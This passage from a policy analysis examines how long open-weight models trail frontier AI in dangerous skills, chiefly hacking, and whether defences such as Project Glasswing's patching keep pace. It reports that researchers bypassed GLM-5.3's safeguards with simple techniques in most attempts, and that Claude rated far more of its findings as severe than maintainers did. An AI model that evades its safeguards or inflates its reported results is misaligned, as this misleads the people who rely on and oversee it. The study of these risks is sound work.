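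The reply therefore assumes that the defences will be adequate by the time the model drops out of oversight. This requires testers to have found the danger, although Heim and Koessler point out that it is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. The testers must also have told the people who can build defences, and those people must have finished in time. The defences must also work without the developer's help. A stockpile of treatments does, but filters and guarded parameters depend on the developer, who may abandon them once the law no longer applies.

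The time society has to prepare before a model drops out of oversight depends on how fast the leading models advance. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, if oversight covers only models trained with at least a tenth of the maximum compute, today's largest model would drop out after about 20 months. If compute grew sixteenfold a year, it would drop out after about 10 months. Stockpiling treatments would take the same time at either rate, so faster AI progress would leave society less prepared when the model dropped out.

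It also matters which duties end. If the compute threshold is used mainly to choose which models to examine, as Heim and Koessler preferred, the company in the example might be allowed to stop repeating its tests in 2027 but would have to keep its filters and security until someone showed they were no longer necessary.

That deals with the old model but not with a new one of equal ability, because nobody has to test a model below the compute threshold. To catch the new model, regulators would have to keep the threshold no higher than the amount of compute that is now enough to reach the known danger. That amount falls as training methods improve, so a threshold meant to catch every model with a known dangerous capability would have to keep falling even as the frontier advanced. Regulators could still examine the leading models most closely.

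## The view that danger depends on defences and on what is already available

On this view, no level of capability is dangerous in itself, because harm depends on what attackers can do compared with what defenders can stop. Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals use. It is dangerous while hospitals run the flawed software and much less so once they have installed the fixes, although the model has not changed. If a known capability has stopped being dangerous, there is little point in tracking it in ever smaller models. Supporters of this view reject step 1 of the four-step argument, which covers a model's capabilities and safeguards but leaves out the state of the world around it.

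*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. It presents adaptation as a complement to controls on which models companies build, since such controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows and also hinder useful applications. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, applies this idea to setting thresholds. It starts from a list of unacceptable outcomes, then sets the margin of safety based on where people will use a model, who might attack with it, what it enables and how resilient society is.

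A capable model might do little harm either because defences stop the attacks or because attackers could carry them out just as well without the model. Defences reduce the number of successful attacks, but an existing alternative only reduces how much difference the model makes, and the attacks may still succeed.

### Marginal risk

The risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put the concept at the centre of the debate about open-weight models. They asked anyone who claimed that such models were dangerous to work through six steps:

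1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A model that explains a dangerous pathogen adds little risk, for instance, if Wikipedia explains it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. As a result, none of the six could by itself show an increase in risk, though this did not make the studies wrong.

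They worked through two cases. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They rated the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people as considerable, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, many of the models could run on a phone, and good defences were hard to think of.

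The low rating for software was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions need checking again because in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen since it began testing, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change as models and defences did, so a new rating would fit their method.

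Even when an equally capable model is already available, a second one can add risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions that would have to hold for the second model to add none. Criminals must know that the first model can help them, they must be able to switch to it easily, and they must gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues thought the last condition unlikely to hold, because criminals may be able to do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

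### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) points out that a capability gets cheaper to reproduce after somebody first achieves it. A government can track the most advanced systems by watching the few largest computing clusters, but to keep one particular capability away from terrorists, it has to watch more and more people as the cost falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land is under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

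She concludes that governments cannot contain such a capability indefinitely and should use the time before it spreads. She calls the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) had described much the same interval as a critical period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors.

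Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can make it end later by delaying the open release of models with new capabilities. Better forecasts make it start earlier, since defenders can begin work before the first dangerous model exists. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were nearly able to do so.

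She does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. AI might advance so fast that several threats arrive together, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no buffer, because attackers would already have the models.

### A threshold that rises with defences

The timing argument becomes clearer as a rule. Let X(t) be the level of capability above which a model in attackers' hands could contribute to a catastrophe, given society's defences at time t. A follower's model with capability c that arrives at time t is dangerous if

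c > X(t)

X(t) rises as defences improve and falls as they weaken, for example if a stockpile of medicine expires or hospitals connect more old equipment to the internet. If defences never changed, X(t) would be an ordinary fixed danger threshold. A better model from a leading developer raises a legal line tied to the frontier, but it raises X(t) only if people use it to improve defences.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A score measures how well a model can break into hospital networks, and X stands at 50. A leader builds a model that scores 60 and gives access only to hospitals and their software suppliers. Their repairs raise X by one point a month, so a score of 60 becomes tolerable after ten months.

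| When an open-weight model scoring 60 arrives | X(t) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 months | 55 | Attackers have five months in which it is dangerous |
| After 14 months | 64 | The defences are already good enough |

The two models differ only in when they arrive. In the first case, the danger ends in month ten only if nobody improves the model before then. Nobody can recall the copies, and if users raise the model's score to 66 by giving it better tools, hospitals will need until month 16 to defend against it.

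AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). With that lag, the hospitals in the example would have to raise X by 1.4 to 2.5 points a month to be ready in time.

A lag of 14 months would not keep them safe for good either. If the leader's models improve by two points a month and the followers stay 14 months behind, then by month 18 the followers' models score 68 and X is also 68. From then on the followers outpace the defences, although the lag has not changed. A constant lag gives defenders a head start, but after that their defences have to improve as fast as the followers' models.

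In reality nobody knows either date in advance. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that gives selected defenders early access and releases the model to everyone later. Early access helps only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers obtain a substitute elsewhere. If defenders finish at a constant rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a constant rate λ and the public release comes after τ years, then

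chance that defenders are first = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 a year, which means they take about 13 months on average. If defenders take six months on average (μ = 2) and the model is released publicly after six months, defenders are first 52% of the time. Waiting a year raises that to 64%, and never releasing the model raises it only to 68%, because attackers have other sources. Doubling the defenders' speed while keeping the six-month release gives 74%, so with these numbers it helps more than any further delay. The calculation leaves out faulty repairs and leaks from the selected defenders, so the real chances would be lower.

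### Using the leaders' models as a defence

Some go further and argue that a follower's model need not be dangerous as long as the leaders' models are better. Leaders benefit from improved training methods too, so they may stay ahead while older capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, is an example. Only a few major technology companies received the model, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS.

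Toner discusses the idea that defences built with GPT-6 could stop attacks made with GPT-5. If this always worked, governments could worry mainly about keeping responsible companies in front. She thinks it can work to some extent in some cases, as one part of using the buffer well. But someone still has to install the repairs a better model produces, in hospitals for example.

Pilz and colleagues add that the defender's model must be far enough ahead of the attacker's. The gap is widest against individuals and much narrower against a hostile state or a rich but irresponsible company. It also shrinks in any field where models approach the best possible performance, although a leader with more computing power could still run more copies. Defenders may also need legal permission. An AI system that protects a network needs access to it, and one that protects people from manipulation might have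 to read their private messages.

Restricting a model to a few defenders can also leave other defenders behind. In Commey's baseline case, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, while the many small organisations that need protection have a 50% chance. A public release would therefore increase the small organisations' capability more than the sophisticated attackers' capability. But it would also help opportunists who could not otherwise get such a model, so Commey does not conclude that release is always better.

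### Software, pathogens and loss of control

The idea of a rising threshold fits software best, because a supplier can write a repair once and send it to every customer, and attackers can no longer use that flaw against anyone who has installed it. Defenders still have the harder task, since they must deal with every serious flaw and an attacker needs only one. Finding flaws faster is also not enough. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* reports that the gains in discovery after Mythos did not lead to faster repairs.

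Biological defences cannot be put in place as quickly. Somebody has to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A leader's superior model may therefore help little. Other measures can still raise X(t). Companies that make DNA can screen orders, governments can stockpile protective equipment, and health services can detect outbreaks earlier. Screening can work even against an attacker with an excellent model if the attacker still has to buy the DNA. But these are large physical programmes, and a buffer of a few months would give time for only a small part of the work.

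The idea fits loss of control worst. Toner excludes this hazard from her argument because humanity has little experience with machines more capable than itself. Pilz and colleagues point out that if advanced models are hard to control, they may also be hard to use for defence. A leader's lessons about controlling its own model protect people from a follower's model only if the follower applies them, whereas a software repair protects a hospital whatever the attacker does. For loss of control, X(t) may hardly rise during the lag, so the four-step argument still mostly holds.

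Marginal risk is not much help here either. Koessler and colleagues considered it suitable for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but less suitable for harms that AI creates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, then the increase they cause, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis.

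### The baseline problem

Any estimate of marginal risk depends on what the new model is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

The choice of baseline can change whether a model is approved. Suppose a certain kind of attack had a 1% yearly chance of succeeding in 2023, each new model adds half a percentage point, and a regulator rejects any model that adds more than one point. If the regulator compares each model with the one before, every model passes, and after twelve releases the yearly chance is 7%. If it compares each model with the 2023 level, it rejects the third. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls the gradual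 increase a "boiling frog" dynamic.

A developer could also pass the test by taking smaller steps, as the blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out. Four releases that each add half a point of risk would pass, even if a single release that added two points would fail. The post says the problem grows with the number of developers, since ten companies that each add 1% a month together add 10%.

A commenter objected that developers' risks overlap, so they can't simply be added together. In their example, three companies each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, the first to succeed decides the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that its AI is not safe. The total risk is 89%. With only two companies it would be 86%, so the third adds less than three points. The post's author accepted the correction, but the correction makes the baseline problem look worse, because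 any of the three companies could truthfully report a marginal risk of under three points. Their reports would add up to less than nine points, leaving the other 80 unreported.

Raman and colleagues considered comparisons with earlier releases a "slippery slope", particularly for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw if the total risk turns out to be too high. Koessler and colleagues saw a further danger in counting models that competitors are expected to release, because each company could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will do the same.

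A fixed baseline avoids this but has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that it could handicap careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in the world since the chosen date. The first objection is about competition, so a better way of measuring risk will not remove it. Fixing the date for attackers' AI tools while keeping the defences up to date would partly answer the second. A regulator would ask how much a model helps an attacker who otherwise has only the AI of 2023 but faces today's defences. More capable models would then become acceptable if hospital software improved, but not if a rival released a model recklessly.

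## How long followers take to reach the leader's level

The lag between the leader and its followers determines how long defenders have to prepare and how soon a regulator has more developers to watch. Researchers can estimate it from the cost of training, which falls every year, or measure it by comparing followers' models with the leaders' older ones. In 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind in tests of hacking skills. That is shorter than the lag estimated from training costs for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute.

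### Two effects of falling costs

Pilz and colleagues start with the money a developer spends on training. The price of hardware determines how many calculations the money buys, and the quality of the training methods determines how good a model those calculations produce. In symbols,

performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

where f_h converts dollars into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance. Both conversions improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021 the computation that a dollar bought from AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022 better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy at recognising images every nine months. Training a program to 93% accuracy on a standard image test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Language models have become cheaper too. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and by 2022 a company called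 Mosaic said it could match that model for a tenth as much.

These improvements lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). They also let developers train a better model on a given budget (the performance effect). Because the leader benefits from the performance effect too, cheaper training does not by itself let followers overtake it.

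Suppose the cost of reaching a given capability falls tenfold every year (all numbers here are invented). In year 0, a dangerous capability X costs $1 billion, the more dangerous Y costs $100 billion, and the still more dangerous Z costs $10 trillion. Three developers keep their budgets fixed. The table shows the most advanced capability each can afford.

| Budget | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
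| **$1 billion** | X | Y | Z |
| **$10 million** | None | X | Y |
| **$100,000** | None | None | X |

The richest developer gets every capability first, but by year 4 all three developers have X. Someone who watched only the gap between the two richest developers from year 2 onwards would see no change, while X spread to a developer with a budget of $100,000.

Like this example, the model of Pilz and colleagues assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone benefits from improvements at the same time, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and may keep some of their methods secret, which widens their lead. Publishing a model's parameters narrows the lead, because followers can then use that model without training one themselves.

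### A formula for the lag

Let C* be the training compute the leader needed to reach some level, and C_f the compute a follower can afford at that moment. Better methods divide the compute needed for that level by a every year, and the follower's compute grows by a factor of b every year. After t years the level requires C*/a^t, and the follower has C_f × b^t. The follower catches up when the two are equal:

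C_f × b^t = C* / a^t

(a × b)^t = C* / C_f

t = ln(C* / C_f) / ln(a × b)

| Leader's compute compared with the follower's | a = 6, b = 2 | a = 3, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **10 times** | 0.93 years | 1.53 years |
| **1,000 times** | 2.8 years | 4.6 years |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap, a follower with a thousandth of the leader's compute takes only three times as long as one with a tenth. This makes it less likely that small budgets will keep a capability rare for decades.

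The growth factor b combines cheaper chips with bigger budgets. If chips keep improving at their past rate, a follower with a flat budget still gets about 1.4 times as much compute each year, and with a = 6 it closes a tenfold gap in about 13 months. If its compute grows fourfold a year, which is Heim and Koessler's estimate for training compute in general, it closes the gap in just under nine months.

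Secrecy adds to the lag. If the leader keeps each new method to itself for six months, the follower always works with methods six months old. With a = 6 and b = 2, the time to close a tenfold gap then rises from 11 months to 15.

If a × b is greater than 1, the formula gives a finite time to reach any fixed level, but a particular follower may still not reach it. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large training run is also a difficult engineering project that needs talented researchers, and a follower may lack the people or the data.

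### How fast training becomes more efficient

The value of a is hard to measure because tests of AI models quickly become too easy. A test that challenged the models of 2022 cannot distinguish between those of 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They fitted 1,324 results to the equation

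score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

Ho and colleagues next separated the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, using three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family shared the same methods and data, so differences in capability came mainly from compute. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 units of capability. For scale, GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. Among the most capable models, better methods added about 0.30 units a year at constant compute. Dividing 0.30 by 0.39 gives the yearly saving in powers of ten. The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

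That estimate is very uncertain. The first Llama family implies a fivefold yearly gain, the second fourfold and the third twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the twentyfold figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

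The uncertainty carries over to the lag. If the follower's compute doubles every year, a tenfold gap takes 3.3 years to close when a = 1 and six months when a = 50. The formula is therefore better at showing what the lag depends on than at predicting its length.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues assumed that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that small developers gain less. Most of the individual language model training innovations tested saved a little compute at any scale. Together, these savings were less than tenfold and accounted for only about a tenth of the overall improvement at 2023 compute levels. Much of the remaining improvement depended on scale, so it helped developers with a lot of compute more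 than those with little.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar experiment on a smaller version of GPT-2. Three techniques that work at any size together gave the same benefit as 3.5 times more compute. Techniques that need a large scale, especially the transformer (the design behind modern language models), can be worth 10 to 50 times more compute, or more. Some of them do nothing for a small model or make it worse.

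The researcher Tom Davidson objected that developers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of top chips, far more than an independent researcher can get. The experiment covered the first stage of training and left out later stages and techniques that let a model think for longer, which may spread more easily.

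If these findings are right, a is smaller for poorer followers. Suppose it is 3 for a small laboratory and 6 for a large company. With compute doubling every year, the laboratory needs 3.9 years to close a thousandfold gap, while the company needs 2.8. A well-funded follower loses much less time. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale, and it had enough compute to use them.

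### What tests of hacking skills show

A danger threshold concerns particular skills, so tests of those skills are more informative than general scores. Most of the recent evidence is about hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated company networks. The attack on one network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

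The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined the results of several tests into one score for hacking and another for overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate hacking index from the research institute Epoch AI to assess Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

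| Tester | Follower's model | Skill | Leader's model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking overall | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
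| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking overall | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

In AISI's tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The institute considered the network attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them and could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at long projects. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

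AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April. Two later models provide some evidence on this.

The first is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leaders. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser, it scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. The gap was widest for the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The leading models managed this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

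On The Last Ones, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This came about three months after AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 has reached the same level if a threshold requires only one success, but not if it requires reliable success. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers would probably get fewer attempts, because the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

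GLM-5.3 came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete attacks without human help, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated ones. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own figures are similar. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on the Chrome test, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview, though the two scores are only roughly comparable because they come from different testers. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78%.

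### How to read a measured lag

Across all skills, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a looser estimate of less than a year. These figures usually come from taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Starting from the leader's score and measuring how long an open model takes to reach it can give a longer lag.

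Epoch AI's published scores for 2025 show how much the measured lag depends on the method. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 Thinking model scored 145.3 in July. No closed model had reached 145.3 before o3, so the Qwen model looks three months behind. But no open-weight model in Epoch AI's table had reached 146.8 by mid-December, eight months after o3's release. The margins of error for o3 and the Qwen model overlap, so they may have been equally capable. If a danger threshold lay between the two scores, the first method would give a lag of three months and the second a lag of at least eight.

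Both methods show that open models used to be further behind. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the first open-weight model to pass that score, Meta's largest Llama 3.1, came 16 months later, in July 2024.

The measurements also start from a leader's release or announcement, but the leader may have had the capability for months by then, as DeepMind did with Gopher. They cover open-weight models, and other closed developers may be closer to the leader. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the rate they measured.

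Evidence on biology is older and less consistent. In August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and it still did worse than o3, which was almost four months older. CAISI's biology tests of GLM-5.2 measured whether and in how much detail the model would answer sensitive questions, but not whether its answers were correct. The lag of a few months for hacking may not apply to pathogens.

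### Distillation and downloads

The measured lags of four to seven months are short compared with the formula's results. If a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, catching up in seven months requires a × b to be about 50, and catching up in four months requires 1,000. In the example with a = 6 and b = 2, a × b is 12, so a lag of four to seven months implies that the leader had only two to four times as much compute as the follower. Some followers may be that close, but they may also have found a way to catch up that takes less compute than repeating the leader's work.

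One such route is distillation. The follower sends the leader's model a large number of questions and uses the answers as examples to imitate, so its own model does not have to discover good answers by trial and error. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of a, so any savings from distillation come on top of it. If distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of d, the lag becomes

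t = ln(C* / (d × C_f)) / ln(a × b)

If the gap is tenfold, with a = 6 and b = 2, setting d to 3 as an illustration shortens the lag from 11 months to just under 6.

A follower cannot begin distilling a leader's model without access to it, so the leader can delay distillation by restricting who may use the model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 still appeared within five months. It might have appeared sooner if Mythos Preview had been open to everyone.

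A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission appear comparable to the original on selected tests but do not match its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and gave the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as an example.

CAISI's results give mixed evidence about distillation. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. This would be expected if the memorandum is right, but a developer that tuned its model to public tests without distilling anything could get the same result. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, although a distilled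 model might be expected to be especially weak at hacking, since the leaders' public models often refuse to demonstrate it. None of these comparisons separates the effect of distillation from that of the follower's own research.

Once a follower publishes its model's parameters, people who do not train models can use it with only enough compute to run it. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hosting websites can take a dangerous model down, which makes it harder for casual users to find, but they cannot remove the copies people already have.

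Commey warns against treating a model's release date as the date the danger begins. Attackers still have to switch to the new model and then prepare and carry out an attack. That can take much longer than downloading the model, particularly in biology, where they also need materials and a laboratory.

### Whether followers converge on the leaders

Some researchers expect "meek models", trained on modest budgets, to become almost as good as the leaders' models. They argue that if each extra dollar of compute improves a model less than the last, the leader's larger budget eventually makes little practical difference. Pilz and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute can hardly improve on them.

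In CAISI's tests, the gap between follower and leader was small in some skills and large in others. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of advanced school mathematics problems, and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on translating software from one programming language to another, compared with 80% for Mythos Preview, and 21% on the Chrome test, compared with 57%. The mathematics problems had become too easy to reveal a difference between the models, so someone who looked only at those scores would wrongly conclude that the follower had caught up.

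Ho and colleagues' data do not suggest general convergence. In their results, capability rises by about the same amount each time compute is multiplied by ten, so a leader with ten times the follower's compute stays about 0.39 units ahead however large both budgets become. If the leader's compute grows faster, its lead widens. Suppose the leader starts with ten times the follower's compute, and the leader's compute grows fourfold a year while the follower's doubles. After three years the leader has 80 times as much. With a = 6 and b = 2, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level will have grown from 11 months to 21. The follower still crosses every threshold the leader crossed, but after a longer delay each time.

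The shorter lags of 2026 do not prove that followers are catching up either, because a lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If leaders used to gain one point a month and now gain two, the lag of a follower that stays eight points behind falls from eight months to four. The actual average gap since January 2026 has been eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

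For a single dangerous skill, the ceiling on how much help a model can give may matter more than the overall race. Once a model can guide a graduate through every step of making a known pathogen, a better model can add little to that danger, and followers will in time provide the same help. Hacking has shown no such ceiling so far. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt to break into it, but the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed.

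## Whether defences improve before followers arrive

A lag removes the danger only if defenders finish their work before it ends. In 2026, software companies had a little under five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of a comparable open-weight model. They fixed some flaws in that time, but by November open-source projects had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In cryptography, nobody knows how long defenders have before someone repeats the discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. In biology, more than a year has passed since the leading developers adopted stricter safeguards, and physical defences have a mixed record.

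### Software flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The project started with twelve large technology companies and found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. It then added roughly 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

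Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It held back the model's parameters for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. From the end of August, attackers could therefore download a model with most of the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from them since April.

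How much had defenders repaired by then? The best public figures cover open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) tracks its findings on a public dashboard. Outside security firms check many of them before Anthropic sends them to maintainers, the volunteers and employees who look after each project. These were the totals on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
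| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed that projects had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, by May 22. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the number patched at 421 by early September, just after GLM-5.3 became available. By November, projects had patched 629, or 12% of those reported. The backlog of unpatched flaws still tripled between May and November, from about 1,500 to about 4,500, because Anthropic reported more than six flaws for every one that projects patched.

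The security firm VulnCheck gives a bleaker account. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixed flaws, and only 15 new fixes since September against almost 12,000 new findings. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 flaws had been sent to maintainers but not marked fixed.

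KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributed the gap between 217 and 629 to different counting methods. VulnCheck's 217 covers the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed. The 629 figure includes every reported flaw for which a project has released a fix, whether or not the maintainers replied to Anthropic. By that count, projects patched about 208 flaws between early September and November, not 15. KIberblick also pointed out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. But even at the faster rate, clearing the existing backlog would take more than three years.

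Some reports in the backlog may be false alarms or describe minor flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that some of these may be wrong. According to VulnCheck, maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as low severity. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

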